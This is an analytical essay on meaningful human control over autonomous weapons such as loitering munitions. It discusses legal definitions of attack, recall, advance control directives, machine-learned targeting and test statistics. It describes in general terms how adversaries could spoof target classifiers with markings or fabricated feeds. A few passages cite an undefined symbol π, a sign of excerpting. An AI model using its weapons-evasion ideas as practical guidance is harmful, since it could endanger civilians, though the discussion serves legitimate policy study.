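Even if machines decide nothing, a human may not have decided each strike. McFarland offers two possibilities, that a human makes the decision live or that a human defined the decision process earlier. A third possibility is that nobody decided about the particular target. For example, a programmer might decide that objects of a certain shape count as targets, and a commander might decide to search a valley on Tuesday. Neither would have decided that a truck in that valley was a military objective, because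 neither knew it was there. A reader commenting on the post made a similar point, asking whether a programmer's choice of software architecture really corresponds to an assessment that a particular object is a military objective.

McFarland can accept much of this, since he allows that the human decision may become broader. Soldiers have often attacked without judging each person they might hit, as when gunners shell a trench. Wood adds that "attack", as a technical term in international law, can cover a larger concerted effort as well as a single strike. But the gunners know about the trench, and somebody has judged it a lawful target, whereas the user of a loitering munition has judged only a description and an area. That earlier decision is a human one, but it concerns a type of object, so it cannot simply stand in for a decision about the object the munition hits.

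### What the term excludes

If control by human-written software always counts as human control, few if any weapons lack it. A gun that fires at anything that moves would qualify, and so would a gun that picks its targets at random, as long as a person wrote the random number generator. The term would exclude little besides malfunctions, so it could not help diplomats decide which weapons to restrict.

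Another reader raised a version of this objection in a comment on McFarland's post, asking what is "meaningful" about control that works only in a limited range of situations, and only if all goes as planned. According to the reply, one should judge this by the combined effect of every form of control on the weapon, including live inputs from an operator and the instructions in its software, though the definition of MHC did not appear to be settled. On this view, the random gun is under human control, and only the requirement that control be *meaningful* excludes it from MHC, since nobody could show that it would follow the commander's intent or the law.

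This rescues the argument, but MHC then adds little to existing obligations. If MHC means whatever measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all applicable constraints, a commander who can show that the operation does so has already shown MHC. McFarland may accept this, because he holds that existing constraints govern autonomous weapons just as they govern any others. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, want more from the term, which for them raises the question of what kinds and levels of control people ought to exercise over weapons. McFarland's argument establishes at most that software is one kind of control, not how much of each kind people ought to exercise.

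Not all supporters of MHC want a human to fire every weapon. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff, an early theorist of MHC, writes that it was always about processes and rules that humans create and govern, and was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons. An earlier paper, which she discusses in the essay, placed MHC at three levels: before, during and after a war. Someone with this view can agree with McFarland that rules written beforehand are a form of control, and still ask whether the rules are good enough.

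Other campaigners did ask for more. The organisation Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that control over overall operations was not enough. Wood calls such a standard a "ban in disguise" because a rule that requires a person to take part in each strike forbids every AWS by definition, including the ship's gun in case A. This reasoning holds if an "individual attack" means a single strike. But "disguise" is not quite the right word, because these groups also called openly for a ban, as Wood acknowledges.

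Wood's own test does exclude "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their own judgement, as opposed to will-extending ones. His main example, perhaps unexpectedly, is decision support software like that in case C. If an officer simply defers to the software's recommendations, Wood denies that the officer meaningfully controls anything. Someone who launches an AWS, by contrast, has to think beforehand about the targets, the bystanders and the limits to set.

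Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who sets the parameters of decision support software does much the same thing as the user of an AWS. He answers that the user of an AWS must consider the full context of the engagement in advance. But users do not always do so, and a commander who launches a munition on its factory settings because everyone else does has offloaded as much judgement as an officer using decision support software. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and he allows that some decision support software improves its user's judgement. His distinction therefore seems to depend more on how careful the user is than on which kind of system they use.

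### Control and dignity

McFarland keeps several common objections to autonomous weapons out of his account of control. One is that highly autonomous weapons would violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which apply under the law of war in cases that treaties don't cover. Another is that attacks by such weapons would erode the dignity of enemy combatants and of civilians caught up in them. Critics also argue that countries would go to war more readily if machines replaced their soldiers, because fighting would be politically easier for their governments. McFarland does not reject these arguments. He suggests that if they are persuasive, it may be better to recognise a minimum level of human involvement as a separate requirement than to treat it as part of control.

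The separation is easiest to defend for the objection that autonomous weapons make war politically easier. Remotely piloted drones also keep a government's own soldiers away from the fighting, even though a pilot gives every order to fire. A government could therefore meet the strictest demand for live control and still be tempted to go to war because its soldiers would be at little risk. Public conscience is a harder case, because better control might reassure people who fear mistakes but not those who object to any killing by a machine.

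The sharpest disagreement is over dignity. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, arguments for meaningful human control usually focus on safety, precision, responsibility and dignity, so many supporters see dignity as one purpose of control. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) cites a fuller account by Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), who give human control three roles. A person should act as a failsafe when a weapon malfunctions, responsibility for wrongful acts should be clear, and humans should make the decisions that affect individuals' lives, physical integrity and property.

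McFarland could in principle meet the demands for a failsafe and for clear responsibility with some mixture of technology and procedure. Better software alone could not meet the demand to keep decisions in human hands, because that demand is about who decides, not how well the weapon performs. He might reply that the people who wrote and deployed the software already make those decisions. The argument then returns to whether a decision about a type of target counts as a decision about the person the weapon kills.

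Battaglia builds on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that moral obligations arise from demands that people make on one another. On this view, to be responsible, someone must be able to recognise others as moral equals and respond to blame with a justification or remorse. A machine can do neither, which Battaglia takes to support, at least in principle, the view that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong however advanced they become. McFarland starts from nearly the same premise, that a machine does not decide as a person does, but infers that the decision still belongs to people.

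On McFarland's definition, a commander could have excellent meaningful human control over a hypothetical munition that made fewer mistakes than any pilot and never hit a civilian. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose position Battaglia opposes, argues that it would be unethical to forgo machines that could reduce casualties. But for someone who thinks each killing needs a person's judgement at the time, the munition's record would not be enough, because nobody would have considered whether the particular soldier it killed should die.

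The position that everyone killed in war is owed another person's judgement at that moment is hard to hold consistently, because it would also make much ordinary artillery fire wrong. A howitzer crew usually cannot see the people under its shells, and those people cannot address the crew or plead with it.

A supporter could make the more modest demand that a person have a chance to show mercy. A retreating soldier is generally a lawful target, but a drone pilot who sees one can still decide not to fire. A munition with fixed software will attack anyone who fits its target profile, unless its designers foresaw the case and wrote an exception. The power to spare someone is a form of control over the weapon, so dignity and control may be harder to separate than McFarland suggests.

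None of this is a reason to object to the ship's gun in case A, at least while it fires only at uncrewed missiles. The concern about dignity is strongest for weapons whose target profiles describe people, but it also applies to weapons that attack vehicles with people inside.

The choice of label affects negotiations. If MHC already includes a person's judgement about each killing, a government that accepts MHC accepts that as well. If dignity needs its own requirement, as McFarland proposes, its supporters have to win separate agreement on it in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

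## Control over a task fixed in advance

The last human judgement about a loitering munition may come at launch, hours before it strikes. Richard Moyes, speaking for the organisation Article 36 at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, said that the user's knowledge can go out of date during that time because people and objects may enter or leave the area unexpectedly and the commander's aims may change. Anyone who holds that a well-defined task keeps a weapon under human control has to explain how that control lasts while nobody is watching.

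### What counts as an attack

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, even a defensive one. A crew whose gun shoots down a missile in self-defence is therefore carrying out an attack. The definition leaves open where one attack ends and the next begins. Commanders must verify targets and weigh civilian harm for each attack, so the more a single attack covers, the fewer separate judgements they have to make.

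Suppose a commander plans to destroy ten trucks in a day. Nine are in open country, but the tenth has broken down beside a crowded clinic, and hitting it would probably kill 20 civilians. Taken alone, the tenth strike is plainly disproportionate. If all ten strikes count as one attack, the commander weighs the 20 deaths against the value of ten trucks, and the attack may look acceptable. Moyes warned that people who judge only the broad operation may approve it even though some of the actions within it would break the law.

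This is a strong reason to demand control over individual attacks and not only over operations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum to CCW delegates, gives others. A person who chooses when a weapon fires, and at whom, may hold back out of empathy. That person can also be held directly liable for an unlawful strike, whereas a commander who merely released a weapon could say that it had operated independently.

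Moyes also argued from the wording of the Protocol, which addresses its rules on precautions to people. They must direct each attack at a specific military objective and assess what destroying it would achieve in the circumstances at the time. Each attack therefore needs a human legal judgement and some means of acting on it, so a weapon may not go on from one attack to another without a new human judgement, however good its software is. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes, places this judgement at the tactical level, the lowest level of military planning, so a general's order to begin a campaign would not be enough.

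Neither of them equates an attack with a single shot. Moyes accepted that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, such as a group of fighting vehicles in a bounded area that the commander knows about. Wood's complaint that requiring control over individual attacks is a disguised ban therefore does not apply to this version of the requirement. A crew could switch on the ship's gun against a salvo of missiles and treat the whole engagement as one attack.

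This version is weak because nobody has settled how large an attack can be. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what is near each one. Moyes asked at what point a legal assessment becomes unreasonable, and conceded that the law alone does not settle this. The law does set one limit, in Article 51 of the Protocol, which forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. Its drafters had shells and bombs in mind, and the rule does not clearly fit a munition that selects trucks one by one, but such a munition raises the same worry about a single decision covering many places.

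Moyes feared that armed forces would stretch the word "attack" to fit what their weapons could do. National weapon reviews would then offer little protection, since reviewers would be applying a standard that the armed forces had already loosened. The fear is reasonable, because an army with a munition that can operate for nine hours has an interest in counting all nine hours as one attack.

### Calling off an attack

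Under Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This requires someone to learn the relevant fact and be able to act on it.

Suppose that 20 minutes after the launch of a loitering munition, an officer watching another drone's camera sees families in trucks heading into the search area. The officer now knows that the attack should stop and must call it off if the munition has a working link, but cannot do so without one.

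The Protocol does not expressly require every weapon to be recallable, and armies have always fired shells that nobody can call back. On a lenient reading, the duty to cancel ends at what Wood (2026) calls the moment of "no return", after which the user can no longer change anything. For a shell, that moment usually comes no more than a minute or so before impact. For a munition without a radio link, it may come hours before. Oddly, this reading means a commander could shorten the duty by choosing a weapon without a radio.

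Moyes read the rule more strictly, saying that there should be a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack and that a weapon operating for a longer period needs a clear capacity for timely intervention. A position between the two seems to fit the text best. Article 57 also obliges attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, so a commander who could have done the same job with a recallable munition needs a good reason to send one that cannot be recalled. If no recallable munition is available, the commander has to be surer beforehand about who will be in the area. Wood largely agrees on this last point, writing that precautions will probably need to be more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow.

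A communications link is most likely to fail where armed forces most want autonomy. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) expected the United States to stop keeping a person in the loop, partly because an enemy can jam or hack the connection. Both taught international law at the US Naval War College and opposed a ban on AWS. If they are right about jamming, an order to abort may not get through either. Designers can make a munition abort when it loses contact, but then the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If they make it continue, its operators can recall it only as long as the enemy doesn't cut the link.

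Trophy is an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets and grenades. When asked about mounting it on an uncrewed vehicle, a speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that nobody should use it where communications were unreliable. An operator who let it run after losing contact would be accountable for that decision.

Radio works badly under water, so operators need other ways to control torpedoes. The Sea Hake stays connected by cable to its operator, who can redirect it in response to new information. The MU90 finds its target alone after launch, and its users rely on a limit programmed in advance that stops it from operating above a certain depth, which should keep it away from ships on the surface.

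### Limits in place of a supervisor

Wood thinks limits of this kind can amount to meaningful control without live oversight. Some limits are physical. A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles will not attack a city 50 miles away. A timer can switch a weapon off after an hour. Other limits are settings like those Boothby listed, such as the search area and how closely an object must match the target profile.

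His main example is an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with sensors for sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or large farm machines. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers have stopped work but enemy tanks are still deployed. They can also require all the sensors to agree before it fires. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, that requirement would make it miss real targets, so users might switch off the vibration sensor there. Adding a camera might make the weapon usable where both tanks and bulldozers are present. Users could also load a list of markings that identify what it must never attack.

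Each of these settings rules out some outcomes before launch. On Wood's account, they amount to control because someone who understands the weapon chooses them for the mission at hand. Choosing settings is not enough, because a careless operator does that too. The account therefore depends mostly on Wood's requirement that the operator be competent.

Existing practice partly supports his view, since armed forces have mostly kept AWS to narrow tasks in fairly predictable surroundings. But people have also supervised most of these weapons in real time, according to the ICRC, so their record cannot show how safe the limits would be without that supervision.

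Wood also compares an AWS to a grenade. A soldier throws one into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The grenade cannot tell civilians from enemies, and the soldier cannot call it back, yet few people would say the soldier had no control over it. But the grenade goes off within seconds, in a place the soldier has just seen. The comparison supports the claim that a person can control a weapon without being able to recall it, but it does not establish how long that control can last.

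### The fact nobody foresaw

The main objection to relying on limits is that they reflect only what the user thought of beforehand. Wood comes close to this problem in an example about a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner, who can change the setting only early in the morning. A colleague with a medical condition visits, and the cold room may make him ill. Wood holds that the owner controlled the thermostat all along but failed to allow for the colleague, possibly out of forgetfulness.

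That is a fair description if the visit was in the owner's diary. But suppose the colleague rings at noon to say he is on his way. The owner has forgotten nothing and knows the room is too cold, but can do nothing about it. It would be strange to say the owner controls the temperature then, even though the thermostat is still working as the owner set it. An officer who sees families driving towards a munition that has no communications link is in the same position.

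Wood is right that people never fully control outcomes, but that makes the size of the risk important, and this depends on the interval. Commanders can estimate some of this risk. They do not know which civilian trucks will use a road tonight, but they may know roughly how many usually do. There is no useful rate for other surprises, such as the two sides agreeing a ceasefire or an aid agency borrowing army trucks.

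### Ten minutes and ten hours

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk that can be estimated grows with time. Suppose that in case B, an average of 3 vehicles an hour that are not lawful targets enter the munition's search area, and that the munition has a 1% chance of wrongly matching each one to its target profile.

Over 10 hours, 30 such vehicles enter on average, and 1% of 30 is 0.3, the expected number of wrong matches. If the vehicles arrive independently of one another, the number of wrong matches follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The chance of having none is then exp(−0.3), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of at least one is whatever remains:

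chance of at least one wrongful strike = 1 − exp(−rate × time × error)

- For 10 minutes: 1 − exp(−3 × 1/6 × 0.01) = 1 − exp(−0.005), or about 0.5%.
- For 10 hours: 1 − exp(−3 × 10 × 0.01) = 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%.

The formula assumes that traffic stays at the same average rate, that the munition examines each vehicle once, that one error does not make another more likely, and that every wrong match leads to a strike. It also assumes that the munition flies for the whole period unless it makes a mistake, but it may hit a real target first and destroy itself. If military trucks arrive once every five hours on average and the munition always hits the first one it meets, the 10-hour risk falls to about 12%. If there are no military trucks in the area, any strike will be wrongful.

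Errors may also occur together. The 1% might mean that on one day in a hundred the dust is so thick that the munition misidentifies every truck as military. The chance of a wrongful strike in 10 hours would then be about 1% instead of 26%, but an army that sent up 30 munitions on the bad day might hit 30 civilian trucks. Testers would have to find out whether errors occur together as well as how common they are.

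A user can reduce the risk by limiting the area and duration of a patrol, because both change the product inside the formula. Halving the patrol time cuts the 10-hour risk from 26% to about 14%. Halving the search area does roughly the same if traffic is spread evenly, although in practice it matters more whether the area contains a road. Moyes similarly said that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. Halving the error rate would help just as much, but that is harder for a user to do on the day. To make a 10-hour patrol as safe as a 10-minute one, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6,000.

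Sixty 10-minute patrols carry the same total risk as one 10-hour patrol if the army flies them all regardless. A short limit lowers the risk per hour only if someone checks the road again before each launch and is prepared to cancel it. Much of the value of a time limit therefore comes from returning the decision to a person.

The calculation can also show how much the ability to recall the munition reduces the risk. Suppose that four hours into the 10-hour patrol a nearby town comes under fire, and for one hour civilian vehicles enter the area at 60 an hour instead of 3. Without a link to the munition, the chance of a wrongful strike over the whole patrol rises to about 58%. If an officer sees the traffic increasing and recalls the munition at once, the chance is about 11%, all of it from the first four hours. The limits the user originally set are the same in both cases.

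A commander who had seen these figures would find it hard to claim that a mistake on a 10-hour patrol was unforeseeable. However, none of the percentages is a legal threshold, and a mistaken strike is not automatically a violation if the attackers took all feasible precautions.

### Mines, missiles and munitions

Wood argues that if control always had to be live, planting anti-tank mines and launching fire-and-forget homing missiles would be inherently problematic. The table compares such a missile with a mine and with the munition in case B.

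| Weapon | What the user fixes | Usual wait before the strike | Where it can strike | Can the user call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | The place and the trigger | Days, weeks or longer | At or near the place where it lies | Usually not, except by removing it |
| Homing missile | One object | Seconds or minutes | Where that object is | Only in some models |
| Loitering munition | A target profile, an area and a period | Minutes or hours | Anywhere in the area | Only with a working link |

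The user of a homing missile has judged the specific target, and the user of a mine at least knows where the explosion will happen. The user of a loitering munition has neither advantage, so control over the first two weapons does not imply control over this one. Some weapons fall in between, such as the missiles described in the ICRC's 2016 report, which fly to a chosen location and only then search for something that matches their target profile.

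A mine's small area does little to limit the danger if the mine is in the wrong place. A mine with the same 1% error rate, left for a week on a road with the same traffic, would have a more than 99% chance of hitting a vehicle that was not a lawful target. Some sea mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active until their batteries run out. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that the sea mines under discussion could not receive new instructions once in place, and that states reduce the danger by telling other states where they have laid them.

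Human Rights Watch cites mines as a precedent for the opposite conclusion. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation. Human Rights Watch infers that human control was a key factor in deciding what to ban. This is plausible, but control cannot be the whole explanation, because the treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, which victims also set off.

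The Hague Convention of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Human Rights Watch reads this as recognition that such mines are too dangerous without human control, but the rule also tolerates up to an hour without it. Under the treaty's wording, a person can lose control of a mine even though people chose in advance where to lay it and how long it would stay dangerous. Wood would count those limits as a form of control, whereas the drafters seem to have treated the time limit as a way to make losing control tolerable. A drifting mine also leaves the place where someone laid it, so the case for calling it uncontrolled is stronger than for a munition that stays inside its search area.

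### Advance control directives

If the decision before launch has to replace supervision, it makes sense to ask commanders to write it down. Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that they do so in an "advance control directive", which would govern a weapon while people cannot intervene. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

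Devitt is concerned with operations that run too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention, and with large numbers of systems working at once. Commanders would plan these operations beforehand in simulations that slow down the fast ones and speed up the slow ones, so that they could think through each decision at a human pace. Lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience would help them.

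The resulting document would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can work in, and the missions it may carry out. It would record the commander's goals and willingness to take risks, the applicable law, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures, what to do with a damaged weapon, and the records the weapon must keep for later review.

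In case B, the directive could include a stopping rule as well as the area and the hours. Under Devitt's scheme, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, so a commander might require the munition to stop if it counts ten vehicles within an hour. At the usual rate of 3 an hour, this would happen by chance in only about one hour in 900. When the town came under fire, the rule would end the patrol within about ten minutes. The total risk would be about 20%, compared with 58% without the rule and 11% with an immediate recall. The commander would only have to foresee that unusual traffic is a reason to stop, not that refugees might cause it. This partly answers the objection that limits cannot account for unforeseen facts, although a vehicle count would not reveal a ceasefire.

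A directive would also make it easier to hold someone responsible. If a commander had accepted the manufacturer's settings without thinking, an investigator could see that no one had adapted them to the mission. Devitt recognizes that important decisions can become a formality. The proposal may make this more likely, because Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of documents for each weapon so that later directives take less work. A commander in a hurry could copy last month's directive for a road even though the road has since filled with refugees.

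Devitt acknowledges that medical advance care directives have been useful for some patients, such as people with dementia, but that there is a good deal of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every possible turn of an illness in enough depth. Devitt accepts this as a warning for anyone planning to use autonomous systems in confusing conflicts, but replies that such systems can be limited to functions for which planning works, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

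This reply is fair for narrow tasks, but a machine that keeps to its original instructions is not much help when circumstances change. The medical comparison is also limited because patients make choices about their own bodies, while a commander makes choices about other people, who have not consented. In addition, an advance care directive normally guides a relative or doctor who can see the patient's present condition and work out what the patient would have wanted, but nobody has that role when a munition has no communications link.

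## Controllers that learn, and what testing can show

A commander who writes a directive for a loitering munition needs to know how the munition's software will apply it. Engineers can explain how it will do so if they wrote the software as a list of rules. But when the software has learned its rule from examples, nobody has written the rule down, and most of what people know about it comes from tests.

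### How training produces a rule

The ICRC uses air defence software to illustrate a hand-written rule. The software fires when an incoming object's speed and path fall within certain ranges, and an engineer can look up those ranges.

In machine learning, people choose the architecture, the data and the objective. The architecture is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. The data might be pictures of trucks that people have labelled "military" or "civilian". The objective is a score for how well the formula's answers match the labels. Training adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the score. The finished rule is still a π, and a computer carries it out exactly, but it contains no written reason for attacking, such as a gun on the truck's roof.

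People can make all these choices sensibly and still not know what the rule responds to. The ICRC warns that software trained on pictures of cats sitting on chairs may recognise cats only on chairs, or label a picture of a chair as a cat. Similarly, if most of the military trucks in the training pictures stood on mud and most of the civilian ones on tarmac, a munition might learn to attack trucks on mud, and it would still do well in any test that used similar pictures.

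Better pictures would help with the mud, but not with a limit that the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) describes. Moral properties such as innocence do not reduce to physical ones, so a machine can respond only to physical stand-ins, such as the colour of a uniform or the absence of other people nearby. On Miller's view, more learning can make a weapon respond better to these stand-ins, but it does not give it any capacity for moral judgement.

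Some software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation, and keeps whatever scores well. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. McFarland could fairly say that people defined the process that produced this gait, and the robot did exactly what they had rewarded, but they had not foreseen that it would walk this way.

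### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Developers of most civilian systems stop training the model before anyone uses it, an approach the ICRC calls off-line learning. The model does not change after that, and unless its designers add randomness, it gives the same command whenever it receives the same readings. Testers can therefore at least study the rule that will be used in the field.

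With online learning, the rule keeps changing during use. The ICRC mentions a chatbot that soon began to express extremist views. A weapon that learned this way would also have nobody in the field to label its examples. Suppose a fleet of reusable armed drones treats a large explosion after a strike on a truck as a sign that the truck was carrying ammunition, and adjusts its rule. Fuel tankers also explode, so after destroying a few civilian ones, the fleet might learn to seek out tankers, although no commander or engineer had decided that it should.

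Online learning also gives the enemy some influence over π. The enemy can always affect the readings y, for example by moving trucks, but if the weapon also trains on those readings, moving trucks can change its later behaviour too. Miller suggests that unpredictability may be low if designers prevent a weapon from learning during a mission. An army could still retrain its weapons between missions, which would leave each version fixed long enough to test.

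### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability, which people often confuse. Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended, and therefore how often it fails. Predictability is knowledge of what the system will do in particular circumstances. The ICRC uses the term in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome.

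A landmine can be highly reliable because it goes off whenever something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, since anyone can understand the trigger. But it is unpredictable in the broad sense, because the person who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC says a munition that hits the right type of radar every time is also unpredictable in the broad sense, because civilians may be near whichever radar it hits.

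The ICRC's definition of reliability also requires an absence of "unintended effects", which doesn't quite fit its own use of a mine as an example of a reliable weapon. A mine that kills a farmer has presumably had an unintended effect. The distinction works better if "failure" means only that the device deviated from its specification.

Every AWS is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because its surroundings trigger it. Learned software also makes it unpredictable in the narrow sense, since its developers may be unable to explain why it classified a particular truck as it did.

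A hypothetical test shows why the difference matters to a commander. A munition's software classifies 10,000 civilian trucks and wrongly labels 10 of them military, so it is right 99.9% of the time. But all 10 errors are among the 20 water tankers in the test. If nobody notices the pattern, the commander knows only that the munition is reliable and may send it to a town where aid agencies are delivering water. Noticing the pattern would not make the munition more reliable, but it would let the commander keep it away from tankers.

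The limits that Wood proposes in place of a supervisor depend on this kind of knowledge. In his example, an anti-tank weapon mistakes bulldozers for tanks, and its users can work around the fault because they know about it. A weapon that made fewer mistakes, but with no pattern anyone could find, would be harder to restrict sensibly.

### What a clean test supports

Tests measure reliability more directly than predictability, but even for reliability they show less than people tend to assume. If testers show a munition's software 300 civilian trucks and it makes no mistakes, its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate were 1%, the chance of getting through 300 independent trials without an error would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance would be even smaller at a higher error rate.

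If p is the error rate and n the number of trials, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5%:

largest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate, because a weapon with a higher error rate would fail at least one of the trials more than 95% of the time. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. So 300 error-free trials support a claim that the error rate is no more than about 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of 0.1%. A single error in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

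The number of trials needed grows quickly for a weapon that works unsupervised. In the earlier patrol example, the weapon needed an error rate of 1 in 6,000 to make ten hours as safe as ten minutes, and supporting that figure would take about 18,000 error-free trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 pictures show the same 10 trucks from slightly different angles on one afternoon, the software may get every picture of a given truck right or every one wrong. The test then has only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 0.1%.

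The bound also holds only for the mixture of conditions that the testers used. Suppose that 15 of the 300 trucks appeared in thick dust and the rest in clear air. The software made no mistakes in dust, but with only 15 trials, its error rate there could plausibly be as high as 18%. A commander who launches during a dust storm should use that figure, even though the manufacturer probably advertises the 1% figure.

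The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every possible input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. Simulations let them try many more situations, but someone must then establish that the simulation resembles the real world in the respects that matter. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem with rare events on the road, and the ICRC reports that collecting enough data on these may take millions or billions of kilometres of driving.

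Software's confidence in its output cannot replace testing. An image recognition system in a car may label something "94% pedestrian", and the ICRC asks what such a figure means for reliability. The figure shows how reliable the label is only if someone has checked that about 94 in 100 such labels are correct.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/n rule assumes that the trucks in the test and those in the field are random samples from the same population, but an enemy has good reason to make its trucks differ from those tested.

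Suppose 1 civilian truck in 10,000 carries a marking that makes the munition's software classify it as military. Testers who examine 3,000 trucks at random have about a 74% chance of never seeing one with the marking. They would correctly report a very low error rate for ordinary traffic. If enemy forces discover the marking, they could paint it on every civilian truck in the district to draw munitions away from their own vehicles. The error rate there would rise from 0.01% to 100%, even though the software had not changed.

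Researchers have produced similar failures on purpose. The ICRC cites one team that put small stickers on a stop sign to make image recognition software read it as a speed limit sign, and another that made a 3-D printed turtle register as a rifle. Such tricks can be hard to devise because they have to work from different distances and angles, and a trick that fools one model may not fool another. Testers can usefully search for tricks themselves, but this cannot yield a bound like 3/n because they cannot take a random sample of what an enemy might think of.

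An enemy can also feed a weapon fabricated data that happens to match reality. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians walking past a target. The enemy has faked the feed, but real civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief is correct and rests on a feed that has been reliable before, yet the soldier would have believed the same thing if no civilians had been there.

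A test that counted only correct answers would score this as a success. Devitt draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Testers can apply this to a munition by changing only the fact that matters. They could show it the same truck on the same road, first with soldiers in the back and then with families. If it gives the same answer both times, its success on other trucks was partly luck.

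### Bounds, checks and legal review

For weapons that learn, the reply under McFarland's post on the ICRC blog essentially proposes limiting what a weapon can learn and verifying its software "just like any other program". These are separate tasks, and the first is much easier.

Engineers can put a short hand-written rule around a learned one. The outer rule might block the weapon from firing outside a certain area, after a certain time or more than twice, whatever the learned rule outputs. Such a rule is simple enough to check thoroughly. But engineers cannot write an outer rule against attacking civilian trucks, because if they knew how to, they would not have needed a learned rule to recognise trucks. The outer rule can therefore limit where, when and how much a weapon attacks, but within those limits the choice between one truck and another still depends on the learned rule, which nobody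 can read.

Verifying the learned part of a controller gives a probability, not a guarantee. Hand-written software has a milder version of this problem. The ICRC notes that even rule-based systems can behave unexpectedly in complicated surroundings, but an engineer who finds a fault in hand-written code can usually locate the line that caused it. Learned software has no such line, so comparing it with any other program is too optimistic.

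McFarland's position still has some merit. His condition that armed forces must be able to meet their legal duties would probably rule out most online learning in weapons today, a stricter result than the title of his post suggests.

The reply did not settle when learned behaviour requires a new legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews, was written before software could change what a weapon attacks without a change to its hardware.

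It is sensible to review each version of a frozen model that might select different targets, because tests of the old version measured a different π and their results cannot simply be carried over. To support an error rate of at most 0.1% each time, an army that retrained a model every month would need 3,000 error-free trials per version, or 36,000 a year. Reusing the same 3,000 pictures would weaken the evidence, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a fixed test end up with one that is good at that test but not necessarily on other pictures.

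Reviewing a learning process once would save this work, but the reviewers would have to be satisfied with every rule the process might produce from anything the weapon might encounter, including whatever the enemy shows it. Apart from simple limits on area and time, it is hard to see what evidence could support that. If the weapon learns continuously, it changes gradually without producing a new version for a lawyer to review, so someone has to notice the change.

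### Less control or none

The ICRC concludes that the unpredictability of machine learning raises doubts about whether anyone could ever lawfully use it to select and attack targets. Miller, by contrast, holds that control comes in degrees and that unpredictability can reduce it without ending it, so the question is whether the reduction is acceptable in a given case.

He says the answer depends on several things, including whether the weapon learns during the mission, how much force it carries, how far it can travel, how good its sensor data are and whether civilians are nearby. A drone with a small charge that flies a few kilometres to a trench line, long after civilians have left, may be acceptable even if its software is somewhat unpredictable, but the same drone may not be acceptable over a town. Weighing these factors fits the way engineers think about control better than a simple yes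 or no does.

Miller also includes what is at stake in the war, such as a country's survival, though he calls this factor more problematic. The definition of meaningful human control is better without it, because otherwise an army could gain control of its munitions because it had started to lose. A desperate country may have a stronger reason to accept a risky weapon, but its desperation does not help anyone predict what the weapon will hit.

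Miller accepts that control comes in degrees, but he still argues for prohibiting weapons that leave people out of the loop. He would allow some weapons with a person on the loop, under restrictive conditions.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the demand for meaningful human control is misguided. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. She starts from how badly people perform under pressure. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters mistook two American helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People were in control throughout, and one investigation found 130 human errors.

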